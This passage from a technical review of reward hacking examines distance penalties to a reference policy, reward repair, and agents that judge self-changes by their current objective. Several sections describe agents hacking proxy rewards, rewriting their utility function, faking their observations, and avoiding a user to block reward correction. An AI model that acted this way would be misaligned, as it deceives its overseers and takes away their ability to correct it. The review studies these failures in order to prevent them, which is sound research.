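| Language model | A reward model with 70 million parameters replaces one with 8 billion | Model with 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on example answers |
| Tomato gridworld | A sprinkler makes all tomatoes appear watered | Trained on the intended reward, with 10% random actions |

They compared KL and chi-squared penalties on actions, on states, and on state-action pairs. A penalty on states alone has the same guarantee if the rewards depend only on the state. They tried a range of coefficients for each type of penalty, with five random seeds per coefficient. The next table gives the median intended reward at the best coefficient, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Higher is better.

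| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
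| KL on state-action pairs | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on state-action pairs | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Intended reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

There are no separate occupancy results for the language model because the two kinds of penalty are the same there. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not train it on the intended reward, because they found that the larger reward model could be hacked too with enough optimisation.

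With a well-chosen coefficient, almost every penalty prevents the severe losses of unrestrained training. The penalties differ much more in how far they improve on the reference policy. We can measure that improvement as a fraction of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the intended reward. In traffic control, for instance, the gap is 2.28 − 0.93 = 1.35, and the best occupancy penalty closes 2.28 − 1.15 = 1.13 of it, or 84%.

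| Environment | Gap closed by the best action penalty | Gap closed by the best occupancy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 73% | 84% |
| Glucose monitoring | None | 86% |
| Pandemic mitigation | 1% | 21% |

The glucose result fits the argument about accumulating states. Penalising differences in dose prevented disaster but never produced a better policy than the reference. Penalising differences in occupancy recovered most of the possible gain. In pandemic control, even the best penalty recovered only slightly more than a fifth of it. In the tomato gridworld, the best penalised agent scored 9.17, higher than the 8.54 of the agent trained on the intended reward. Training on the intended reward therefore does not always produce the best possible policy, and the percentages may overstate how close the other agents came to it.

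The evidence favours chi-squared over KL less consistently. Chi-squared on state-action pairs gave the best result in traffic, glucose and tomato, but KL on states was best in pandemic control. In traffic, chi-squared on states alone barely improved on the reference policy.

In the language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used another language model to compare the trained models' answers with the reference model's. The median win rates for chi-squared and KL were close, but the KL runs were less reliable. The five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of comparisons. The KL runs won between 12% and 54%, because one of them ended in reward hacking even at the best KL coefficient.

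### Choosing the coefficient without seeing the intended reward

All these figures use the coefficient that gave the highest intended reward, but a real user cannot see intended reward. A user who chose the coefficient by proxy reward would tend to pick too weak a penalty, since hacking raises the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues also selected the coefficients on the same runs they report, which makes every penalised result look somewhat better than it would in a fresh run.

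The choice of coefficient matters because the best value can be close to values that fail. In traffic control, the best coefficient for the chi-squared penalty on state-action pairs was 0.00004. At half that value the median was still good, but results varied so much between seeds that at least one run must have gone badly wrong. At a quarter of that value the median fell to −54.35 thousand, almost as bad as training with no penalty. In pandemic control, halving the best coefficient for the same penalty lowered the median from −11.17 to −27.16, far below the reference policy.

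A very strong penalty is not always safe either. In glucose monitoring, the largest coefficient tested for the chi-squared penalty on state-action pairs was one standard deviation of the proxy reward. The policy trained with it scored −113.3 thousand, well below the reference policy's −72.6 thousand. The theorem never requires a coefficient that large, and a policy that exactly maximised the penalised objective should do no worse than the reference. The likely cause is therefore the training, which relies on an estimated divergence and may not find the best policy.

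In the language-model experiment, the chi-squared penalty worked with more of the coefficients than the KL penalty did. Five of the nine chi-squared coefficients produced a policy better than the reference, and those five spanned a hundredfold range. Two of the nine KL coefficients did so.

The full results also suggest a possible rule of thumb for setting the coefficient. In each of the four other environments, the best chi-squared occupancy penalty used a coefficient of 0.2 standard deviations of the proxy reward, which the designer can measure. By the theorem's formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.98. Applying this rule to state-action pairs in all four would have given the best result in the table for traffic, glucose and tomato, but would have closed only about 1% of the gap in pandemic control. Closing 21% of that gap required a KL penalty on states alone with a different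 coefficient, and the designer would have needed the intended reward to find these settings.

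## Why closeness to a reference can block improvement

In pandemic control, the best penalty closed only 21% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the intended reward. Some shortfall is inherent in the approach, because a distance penalty measures how much a policy's behaviour differs from the reference policy's, and good behaviour can differ just as much as bad. The penalty separates hacks from improvements only if hacks lie much farther from the reference policy per unit of proxy reward than improvements do.

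The traffic experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues show the trade-off. The table gives the median intended reward, in thousands, with a KL penalty on actions. The reference policy scores −2.28 and a policy trained on the intended reward scores −0.93.

| Coefficient | Intended reward | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −45.72 | None, the agent hacks |
| 0.00025 | −1.33 | 70% |
| 0.0005 | −1.52 | 56% |
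| 0.001 | −1.73 | 41% |
| 0.0025 | −1.98 | 22% |
| 0.005 | −2.15 | 10% |

A coefficient of 0.00025 is enough to stop the hack. Raising it further only moves the agent back towards the reference policy, and at 0.005 nine tenths of the possible improvement is lost. A designer who cannot see the intended reward and picks a strong penalty to be safe will probably choose a coefficient near the bottom of this table.

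### Improvements without a guarantee

Theorem 5.1, the lower bound on intended reward, covers only policies that keep to state-action pairs the reference policy also visits. If a policy visits any other pair, the ratio in the chi-squared divergence has a zero denominator, so the divergence is infinite. Suppose a warehouse robot's reference policy always takes a long corridor when a shortcut is available. Every policy that uses the shortcut is infinitely far from the reference, however much time it saves. In practice ORPO caps its penalties, so the penalty for using the shortcut is finite, but the theorem no longer applies.

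A reference policy that sometimes acts at random avoids zero probabilities, but the distances can still be large. If an agent has four possible moves and its reference policy picks one at random 5% of the time, each move the policy doesn't favour has a probability of 1.25%. A new policy that favours one of those moves, with the same amount of randomness, chooses it 96.25% of the time, or 77 times as often. The ratio is the same whether the move leads to the goal or to a hack.

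An improvement may have no guarantee even if it uses only familiar states and actions. In Lemma A.3, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy beats the reference on both rewards, but the bound is never above zero for any policy it covers. Their construction is simplest at a correlation of 0.5. The agent makes one decision per episode, starting in state 1 two thirds of the time and in state 2 otherwise. In state 1 it chooses between two actions, and in state 2 its choice affects neither reward. The reference policy takes each action half the time in state 1, while the new policy always takes the first.

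The last column of the table is an invented alternative to their intended reward.

| | Share under reference | Share under new policy | Proxy reward | Intended reward | Alternative intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, first action | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| State 1, second action | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| State 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Return of reference policy | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
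| Return of new policy | | | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |

All three rewards have a standard deviation of 0.82 under the reference policy. The new policy therefore gains 0.41 standard deviations of proxy reward and 0.82 of intended reward. Its chi-squared divergence is 2/3, so the bound is

$$\frac{1}{0.5}\left(0.41 - \sqrt{0.75 \times 2/3}\right) \approx -0.60.$$

The theorem allows for a loss of 0.6 standard deviations, but the policy gains 0.82. An agent trained with the theorem's coefficient would reject this improvement because the new policy's penalised score is −0.24, below the reference policy's score of 0.

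The alternative reward shows why the bound has to be so conservative. It also has a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy, but under it the same policy change is a hack, because the proxy return rises by 1/3 while the intended return falls by 1/3. The penalised objective depends only on the proxy reward, the two occupancy measures and the coefficient. These are the same in both cases, so no coefficient can allow the change in one and block it in the other. The designer needs more information about the intended reward to tell the two cases apart.

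Laidlaw and colleagues also prove, in Lemma A.4, that for every correlation there is an environment where the bound can be positive and maximising it gives the best policy under the intended reward. They found no general condition that separates these more favourable environments from the others, and they rely on their experiments to argue that improvement is often possible.

Lemma A.2 caps the guaranteed gain at the square root of the chi-squared divergence, multiplied by a factor that rises with the correlation. The last column below gives the smallest divergence at which the theorem could guarantee a gain of one standard deviation.

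| Correlation $r$ | Multiplier | Divergence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 13.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 2.5 |

A policy that only dropped parts of the reference policy's behaviour would have to keep just a fifteenth of it, approximately, to reach a divergence of 13.9. So with a mediocre proxy, the theorem can guarantee a substantial improvement only if the policy moves far from the reference and its proxy gain is near the maximum for that distance.

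Laidlaw and colleagues write in their main text that the bound decreases as the correlation $r$ rises, but their lemma indicates the opposite. Differentiating the bound confirms that it rises with $r$ for any fixed proxy gain and divergence, because the proxy gain, measured in standard deviations, cannot exceed the square root of the divergence.

### Which coefficients can work

Separately from the theorem's guarantee, we can ask when a penalty ranks a good policy first. Consider three policies: the reference, an Oracle trained on the intended reward, and a hacking policy trained on the proxy. Let their proxy returns be $J_{\mathrm{ref}}$, $J_O$ and $J_H$, and let $D_O$ and $D_H$ be the distances from the reference to the Oracle and the hacking policy. Each policy's score is its proxy return minus $\lambda$ times its distance from the reference.

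The Oracle scores higher than the reference policy if $J_O - \lambda D_O > J_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which gives an upper limit on the coefficient:

$$\lambda < \frac{J_O - J_{\mathrm{ref}}}{D_O}.$$

If the Oracle earns less proxy reward than the reference, this limit is negative and no penalty can favour it. The Oracle scores higher than the hack if

$$\lambda\,(D_H - D_O) > J_H - J_O.$$

What this requires depends on which of the two policies is farther from the reference.

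- If the hack is farther away, dividing by the positive difference gives a lower limit, $\lambda > (J_H - J_O)/(D_H - D_O)$.
- If both are equally far away, the penalties cancel, and the Oracle wins only if it earns more proxy reward than the hack.
- If the hack is closer, dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality, so $\lambda < (J_O - J_H)/(D_O - D_H)$. This limit is negative whenever the hack earns more proxy reward, and then no positive coefficient works.

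A successful hack normally does earn more proxy reward than the Oracle, so a coefficient can work only if the hack is farther away. It must then lie between the two limits:

$$\frac{J_H - J_O}{D_H - D_O} < \lambda < \frac{J_O - J_{\mathrm{ref}}}{D_O}.$$

Some algebra shows that this interval contains a value exactly when

$$\frac{J_H - J_{\mathrm{ref}}}{D_H} < \frac{J_O - J_{\mathrm{ref}}}{D_O}.$$

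In other words, the hack must gain less proxy reward per unit of distance than the improvement does.

Suppose the proxy returns are 10 for the reference, 14 for the Oracle and 30 for the hack, and the Oracle is at a distance of 2 from the reference. The Oracle scores higher than the reference only if the coefficient is below (14 − 10)/2 = 2. If the hack is at a distance of 4, the Oracle scores higher than the hack only if the coefficient is above (30 − 14)/(4 − 2) = 8, so no coefficient meets both conditions. If the hack is at a distance of 12, the lower limit falls to (30 − 14)/(12 − 2) = 1.6, and any coefficient between 1.6 and 2 works. The table shows the scores at several coefficients.

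| Coefficient | Reference | Oracle | Hack at distance 4 | Hack at distance 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 26 | 18 |
| 1.8 | 10 | 10.4 | 22.8 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 18 | −6 |
| 6 | 10 | 2 | 6 | −42 |

With the hack at distance 4, the best policy is the hack at low coefficients and the reference at high ones, and the Oracle is never best. The hack gains five times as much proxy reward as the improvement (20 against 4), so it would have to be more than five times as far from the reference for the Oracle to be best at any coefficient. A larger faulty reward increases the distance required without moving the hack any farther from the reference. If a fault in the reward system raised the hack's return to 50, for example, the hack would have to be more than 20 units away.

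### A test in four gridworlds

Opryshko and colleagues checked how often a workable coefficient exists in four gridworlds. They note that choosing a coefficient that was too high or too low could easily make a penalised agent fail, so they looked for any positive coefficient that ranked the Oracle above both other policies.

Opryshko and colleagues used double deep Q-learning (DDQN), an off-policy method that learns a value function, to train the Oracle, the hacking agent and a third agent called Frozen in each gridworld with each of ten random seeds. Frozen, which served as the reference, stopped learning after pretraining in a version of the gridworld without the loophole. They turned each value function into two stochastic policies, one softmax and one epsilon-greedy. The softmax policy gives every action a probability that grows exponentially with its value, while the epsilon-greedy policy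 acts at random 5% of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest value. They estimated occupancy measures and proxy returns from 1,000 runs of each policy.

The table gives the percentage of seeds for which a workable coefficient exists. In Absent Supervisor, a punishment cell lies on the shortest path to the goal, and crossing it reduces the agent's proxy reward only when a supervisor is present.

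| Policy and distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, where a switch turns a penalty for rocks into a large reward, no coefficient worked. In Box Moving and Absent Supervisor, the result depends heavily on how Opryshko and colleagues built the policies. Both halves of the table use the same value functions, but switching from softmax to epsilon-greedy policies raises the figures for Box Moving and lowers those for Absent Supervisor.

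The softmax policies may also represent the trained agents poorly. If two actions have values of 20 and 19, an ordinary softmax takes the worse one 27% of the time, although the trained agent would always take the better one. With epsilon-greedy policies, the distances depend on the 5% chance of a random action. A smaller chance would make every unfamiliar action rarer under the reference, which would increase the distances. The percentages therefore depend on how the policies were constructed as well as on the gridworlds.

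The test also ranks three fixed policies and never trains an agent with ORPO. A trained agent could learn a fourth policy that captures part of the Oracle's improvement while staying closer to the reference, which could make the penalty more useful than the table suggests. But a coefficient that ranks the Oracle above one hack may still rank a different hack above the Oracle. Opryshko and colleagues also note that a coefficient that works for one seed may fail for another, so even a result of 60% does not mean that one setting would succeed in 60% of runs.

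It also matters that Opryshko and colleagues, who ran the test, propose a rival method and chose the gridworlds and the reference policies. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained ORPO in their own tomato gridworld, it improved greatly on the reference policy. The most plausible explanation for the contrast is that the reference policies differed. The one in the tomato gridworld fell short of a policy trained on the intended reward only because of its random actions, so the agent could improve a good deal by making fewer of them. The Frozen agent, by contrast, had to learn new behaviour. Still, whoever ran the test, the algebra above shows that the problem is real wherever a hack gains a lot of reward relative to its distance from the reference policy.

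### A better reference

If the reference policy is already good, staying close to it blocks less improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues show in Corollary A.1 that if the reference is within $\epsilon$ standard deviations of the best possible intended return, the trained policy is within $\epsilon$ minus the guaranteed gain. For example, if the reference is 0.5 standard deviations below the best policy and the guaranteed gain is 0.2, the trained policy is at most 0.3 below the best policy.

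Such a reference is hard to find. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, say that these penalties can produce a high-performing policy when the reference is good enough, and they study the cases where no such reference is available. In a simulation, experimenters can train a reference on the intended reward, as Laidlaw and colleagues did for the tomatoes. Outside simulation, designers have to rely on human demonstrations or an existing controller, and the better these are, the less there is to gain from further training.

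A policy kept close to a reference can also inherit the reference's faults. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training in which an automatic checker accepts some correct answers and some hacked ones. A KL penalty preserves the reference policy's mix of the two, which follows from the formula for the best policy under such a penalty. If the reference gives four correct answers for every hacked one, and the checker rewards them equally, the best penalised policy keeps the ratio at four to one, whatever the penalty coefficient.

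Preserving that ratio helps only if training without the penalty would make it worse. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way*, training made hacked answers rarer on its own. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 blocked this improvement, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

### A reference that moves

Another reply is to update the reference policy as the agent improves. *VIMPO* (2026), which introduces a training method for language models, lists its fixed reference as a limitation. The reference may be a useful guide early on, but later improvements may lie outside the region where it helps. The paper therefore suggests updating the reference periodically, but its experiments kept the reference fixed and so did not test this.

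Ackermann and colleagues found that their summarisation model did better with periodic resets, and they attribute the gain to the shape of the reward around the policies that training finds. Resets led to flatter regions, where small changes in the policy alter the proxy reward only slightly, and the proxy was more accurate there. But their theory leaves open whether training could settle in a flat region where the proxy is wrong. A hack that works equally well in many variations would create such a region.

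*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) replaces the fixed reference with a model that makes minimal corrections to the agent's outputs. The constraint therefore tightens when the outputs get worse and loosens when they get better. In dialogue and code generation, the trained policies received much higher rewards and remained stable even when they moved far from the original model. But higher reward is weak evidence against reward hacking, since hacking also raises reward.

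The risk of moving the reference is that the agent can reach a distant hack in small steps. Suppose each round of training finds the best policy under a KL penalty, and the next round uses that policy as its reference. After $k$ rounds, the policy is

$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{kR(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is the policy that a single round with a coefficient of $\beta/k$ would produce. In the earlier example, where the hacked answer starts at a probability of 1%, one round with $\beta$ = 3 raises it to only 2.7%, but six rounds raise it to 80%, even though every round applies the same penalty. In practice, training may stop well before reaching the best policy in each round, which slows the drift but does not change its direction.

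Theorem 5.1 also does not automatically apply to an updated reference. It guarantees that a policy is no worse than the current reference only if the proxy correlates with the intended reward under that reference. After an update, the designer would have to check the correlation again on the new policy's behaviour. If an update goes wrong without that check, the resulting policy becomes the reference for the next update.

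*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) gives some support to the worry that closeness to a reference can block improvement. It simulates repeated rounds of RLHF, with a new reward model in each round, and compares ways of choosing the policy that starts the next round. Restarting from the original policy each time was the most robust choice, but it left less freedom to optimise.

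### A more accurate proxy

A better proxy relaxes the trade-off without changing the reference. The theorem's coefficient falls from 0.87 standard deviations of the proxy reward at a correlation of 0.5 to 0.44 at 0.9 and 0.14 at 0.99. With a smaller coefficient, the agent can move farther from the reference for the same proxy gain, and the ceiling on the guaranteed gain also rises.

Overestimating the correlation makes the penalty too small. A designer who believes the correlation is 0.9 when it is really 0.5 will apply about half the penalty the theorem requires, and lose the guarantee. Even a correct estimate does not rule out large errors in states the reference rarely reaches.

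Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to correct the proxy in those states. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, trains an agent on the current proxy, and a person then compares the agent's trajectories with those of a reference policy. The method learns a correction to the proxy from these comparisons, and the cycle repeats. When the person prefers the trajectory that the proxy ranked lower, the method mostly lowers the reward of the rejected trajectory rather than raising that of the preferred one, on the assumption that most hacks come from rewards that are too high. The reference policy supplies examples for comparison, so it can be mediocre, and the trained agent can end up far from it.

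In environments from Pan and colleagues' benchmark, repairing the proxy this way matched or beat every alternative that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried, including learning a reward from preferences alone. But the preferences came from a statistical model of human choice, so the experiments don't show how reliably real people would notice a hack. The agent also has to produce a hack before anyone can rate it poorly, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a real highway.

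Repeated correction may also bring diminishing returns. In the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, over-optimisation shrank as successive reward models came closer to the intended reward, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained.

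## Judging a change by the agent's current objective

A distance penalty treats a good change and a bad one alike if both are equally far from the reference policy and earn the same proxy reward. An agent could instead predict how it would behave after a change and score that behaviour by its current objective. Opryshko and colleagues call this current utility optimisation. A utility function assigns a number to each course of events according to how desirable it is, and the agent tries to maximise the expected total.

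Some changes alter the agent's objective, so it matters whether the agent scores them by its current objective or the new one. An agent that scores a future by the objective it would hold in that future has reason to adopt one that is easy to satisfy.

### A chess agent that can rewrite its goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and depends on whether its move was legal and whether either side has just won. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

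Suppose the agent earns an average of 0.6 per step and can make a change without using up a move. With a discount factor of 0.95, its total is 0.6 × 20 = 12. A better search routine would raise the average to 0.7. After the faulty command, the agent would rate every move equally, so it would play carelessly and earn only 0.1 per step by the original standard.

| Change | Score by the objective held afterwards | Score by the current objective | Score by the current objective, ignoring effects on later moves |
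|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Better search routine | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Utility that always returns 1 | 20 | 2 | 12 |

Everitt and colleagues call an agent hedonistic if it scores a change by the objective it would have afterward, and realistic if it scores the change by its current objective. The hedonistic agent types the faulty command, while the realistic agent installs the better search routine. An agent they call ignorant overlooks how a change would affect its own later choices, so it is indifferent between all three options and may ruin itself by accident.

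Let $u_t$ be the utility function at step $t$, and $h_k$ the history up to step $k$, including the moves the changed agent would make. The hedonistic and realistic scores differ only in one subscript:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big].$$

### Changing only what one can prove

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that runs an ordinary problem solver alongside a search for proofs. The program may rewrite any part of its own code, including the proof search, once it has proved that

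$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep searching}),$$

where $u$ is its present utility function. In a relaxed version, "at least as high" replaces "higher", so a rewrite only has to be provably no worse. The same test applies to the utility function, which the machine can replace only if the replacement is provably better by the present one. A function that always returns 1 would normally fail.

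The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its utility function and whatever its designer knows about the environment. If these axioms are consistent, Schmidhuber's theorem shows that each rewrite is better than waiting for any alternative the search might find later, because the value of continuing to search already includes those alternatives.

This standard of proof makes the machine safe by its own utility function, but the machine has to ignore every change that it cannot prove to be an improvement, including those whose proofs would take too long to find. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a further difficulty for an agent reasoning about successors that reason as it does. If the agent's logic is too powerful, it becomes inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously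 bad changes, but if the logic is too weak, the agent cannot approve even obviously good ones.

Schmidhuber did not build a practical Gödel machine, and he left open which theorems to supply as starting axioms. He and his colleagues had already run a simpler method, the success-story algorithm, which undid past self-modifications unless faster reward gains had followed them. If the reward were misspecified, that test would tend to keep a hack, because a hack speeds up reward. This problem is avoided by scoring the predicted behaviour with the agent's current objective, which the hack has not yet altered.

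### Faking the evidence

The utility function in Schmidhuber's main example adds up rewards that arrive as inputs. The proof requirement protects the function, but the machine might still prove that tampering with its inputs is worthwhile.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this possibility with a "delusion box", which lets an agent alter its observations. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out their calculation. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 per step with the box and 0.5 without it, and assigns probability $p$ to the box existing. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step, and not using it is worth at most $0.5p + (1-p)$. The agent should therefore use the box once $p$ exceeds 2/3, and it can explore to become more certain about whether the box exists.

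Ring and Orseau make similar arguments for agents that seek a goal or try to predict their observations correctly, though Hibbard does not consider them complete proofs. Ring and Orseau modelled their agents on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a rational agent that no computer can run, so their results are about incentives rather than a working algorithm.

Hibbard's remedy is to define utility on the agent's learned model of the world instead of on its observations. He uses himself as an example: he cannot see his dogs but believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are, not what he sees. An agent with such a utility function gains nothing from false observations, as long as its model still tracks the actual state of the world.

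The designer has to describe in advance what the agent should care about, for instance a person's name, address and appearance, and hope that something in the learned model matches the description. If nothing does, the agent fails or keeps looking. Hibbard supports the approach with two simple examples and proves, under some further assumptions, that agents will not choose to modify their utility functions.

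According to Everitt and colleagues, this proof shows that at least one optimal policy makes no such modification. This guarantee is weak because it also holds for ignorant agents. In the chess example, the ignorant agent's best options include both leaving the utility function alone and the faulty command. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* proves the stronger result that every optimal policy of a realistic agent is safe. If the agent starts with an optimal policy, any policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations the agent reaches. A successor that acted worse in one of those situations would lower the current score, so an optimal agent would not choose it.

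Everitt and colleagues credit Orseau and Ring as well as Hibbard with earlier versions of realistic scoring. Their own theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do and that its original utility function captures what the designer wants. They did not implement the agent.

### Reward functions that can change

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to agents whose reward function is part of the environment, where both the agent and its user can change it. Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function in force at step $t$. From step $k$ onwards, a standard agent and a current-reward agent maximise, respectively,

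$$\sum_{t>k} R(s_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(s_t;\Theta_k).$$

One version of Rocks and Diamonds begins with a faulty reward that favours rocks. The agent can reverse the sign of the reward for rocks or for diamonds by stepping on special cells. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the reward to favour diamonds. The best policy depends on how the agent plans.

| Agent | What it does about the reward function | What it collects |
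|---|---|---|
| Standard | Makes rocks and diamonds both rewarding | Both |
| Current-reward, anticipates how later rewards will change its behaviour | Avoids the user and the special cells | Rocks |
| Current-reward, ignores how later rewards will change its behaviour | Leaves the special cells alone and does not avoid the user | Diamonds |

Both current-reward agents leave the special cells alone, but only the one that ignores later changes does the intended task. These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it rates states of the world, not later reward functions. The result for the agent that anticipates changes also assumes that the reward function reveals nothing about how the world will develop. These assumptions can fail, for instance if an agent adopts a different reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

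The 2019 paper leaves practical, scalable algorithms to future work, but its companion post, *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, reports a small experiment. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter trained one value function for rocks and another for diamonds, and the agent followed whichever one the current reward description favoured. It earned less reward than a standard agent but was much better at collecting diamonds. Opryshko and colleagues write that none of the earlier works they cite gave a practical evaluation. That is true of the papers, but it overlooks this post.

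The experiment still leaves much untested, because the agent could look up its reward function at any time and the designers knew in advance which two objects the function might reward. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter expected agents that learn values without a model of the world to be harder to convert, and most of the agents in the previous sections learn this way.

### What the argument requires

The case for current utility optimisation rests on four premises.

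1. The current objective ranks outcomes roughly as the designer would.
2. The agent can predict how a change would affect its later behaviour.
3. It applies the current objective to what would really happen, and not to misleading observations.
4. It makes the change only if the resulting score is no lower than the score without it.

If all four hold, a change that the agent makes should not leave the designer much worse off.

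The theory provides no way to get the initial objective right. Everitt and colleagues admit in their 2016 paper that protection against self-modification helps little if the original utility function is bad. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. An agent whose objective already values the boosts will approve of learning to collect more of them.

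The current objective does not have to be exact, because the agent only compares outcomes. If the objective scores every outcome 5 points too high, their ranking stays the same. But suppose a hack would reduce the intended return from 10 to 4. If the objective scores only the hacked outcome too high, by 7 points, the agent compares 11 with 10 and accepts the hack.

A learned objective is especially prone to this kind of error. It is trained on ordinary experience, but hacks often lead to states outside that experience, so the objective may be least reliable when the agent needs it to judge a hack. Opryshko and colleagues froze the learned reward model and removed the filter in one run with Ant, a simulated walking robot. The agent's predicted return rose far above anything it could achieve, while its real performance collapsed. To address this, they first train the objective on seed data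 free of hacking, but they concede that a badly calibrated objective can entrench bad preferences.

Applying the objective to what would really happen is also difficult. The 2019 paper builds on Hibbard's proposal by basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. This works only if the reward function is correctly matched to how the agent represents those beliefs, and if the agent's observations sometimes reveal the truth. Further training can change that representation. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour in the second, even though nothing in the world had changed.

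### Resistance to correction

An agent that protects its current objective will do so whether that objective is good or bad. In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent that anticipates changes to its reward avoids the user so that it can keep collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues list this as an open problem for realistic agents, along with two related problems in which the agent also blocks a change its designer would want. An agent whose utility function changes as it learns what people value has reason to stop learning, because it would later pursue something else. It may also stop exploring, since exploration typically lowers expected utility.

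*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies when agents have a motive to steer the values they learn, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that has no such motive. The agent in the last row of the Rocks and Diamonds table relies on a similar indifference. It plans as though its current reward function will always guide its actions, so it has no reason to prevent a correction.

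However, this is close to how the ignorant chess agent reasons, and that agent had no reason to avoid the faulty command. Indifference lets the user correct the objective but also leaves it open to accidental damage. Everitt and colleagues accept this trade-off in the 2019 paper and think the choice depends on whether it matters more that the agent guards its reward function against accidents or that the user can change it.

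Some proposed agents expect their objective to improve but cannot steer what it becomes. In one design, the agent treats the intended reward as unknown and the user's feedback as evidence about it. In Rocks and Diamonds, this agent goes to the user early to learn what to collect. But the designer has to specify how feedback relates to the intended reward, because the agent never observes that reward and so cannot learn the relation from data. If the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

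In another design, the agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there, and then optimises that predicted function. The designer doesn't have to specify how feedback relates to the intended reward, but the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Both designs can require a lot of computation, and an agent seeking more information might use undesirable means, such as interrogating the user.

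Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining these designs with indifference to changes in the learning process, so that the user could replace that process if it caused trouble and the agent would not resist. This seems the most promising of their replies, but it is still only a proposal. The basic difficulty is that a correction and a corruption can both score badly by the current objective, so the agent needs to know something about where a change came from to tell them apart.

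### Learning updates as self-modifications

Each learning update can change how a reinforcement learning agent behaves later, even though most such agents never edit their own code. Opryshko and colleagues therefore treat each update as a self-modification to be judged. Their method, MCVL, forecasts training with and without a new transition, scores both results by the agent's current learned objective, and admits the transition if including it does not lower the score. Schmidhuber's relaxed rule makes the same comparison but requires a proof instead of a forecast.

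The earlier theorems do not apply to this setting. In the 2016 framework, a policy maps the agent's entire history to an action, so the way an agent learns is already part of its policy. Everitt and colleagues state that ordinary Q-learning updates are not self-modifications in this sense. Their theorem also requires an optimal starting policy, a correct utility function and known consequences for every change, whereas a learning agent has an imperfect policy, an estimated objective and an approximate forecast of what a change will do.

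MCVL also inherits some resistance to correction because it considers how an update would change later behaviour. Suppose a designer repairs a faulty reward after the agent's reward model has learned to assign high reward to the fault. Training on transitions with the repaired reward would lead the agent away from behaviour that scores highly under its current objective, so the filter could reject the experience that would correct it. MCVL resists correction less than the agent that avoids the user, because it only screens experience and does not plan actions to keep the designer away. The designer can still retrain the evaluator or switch off the filter, but first has to notice that the objective is wrong.

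## How the filter forecasts and scores a transition

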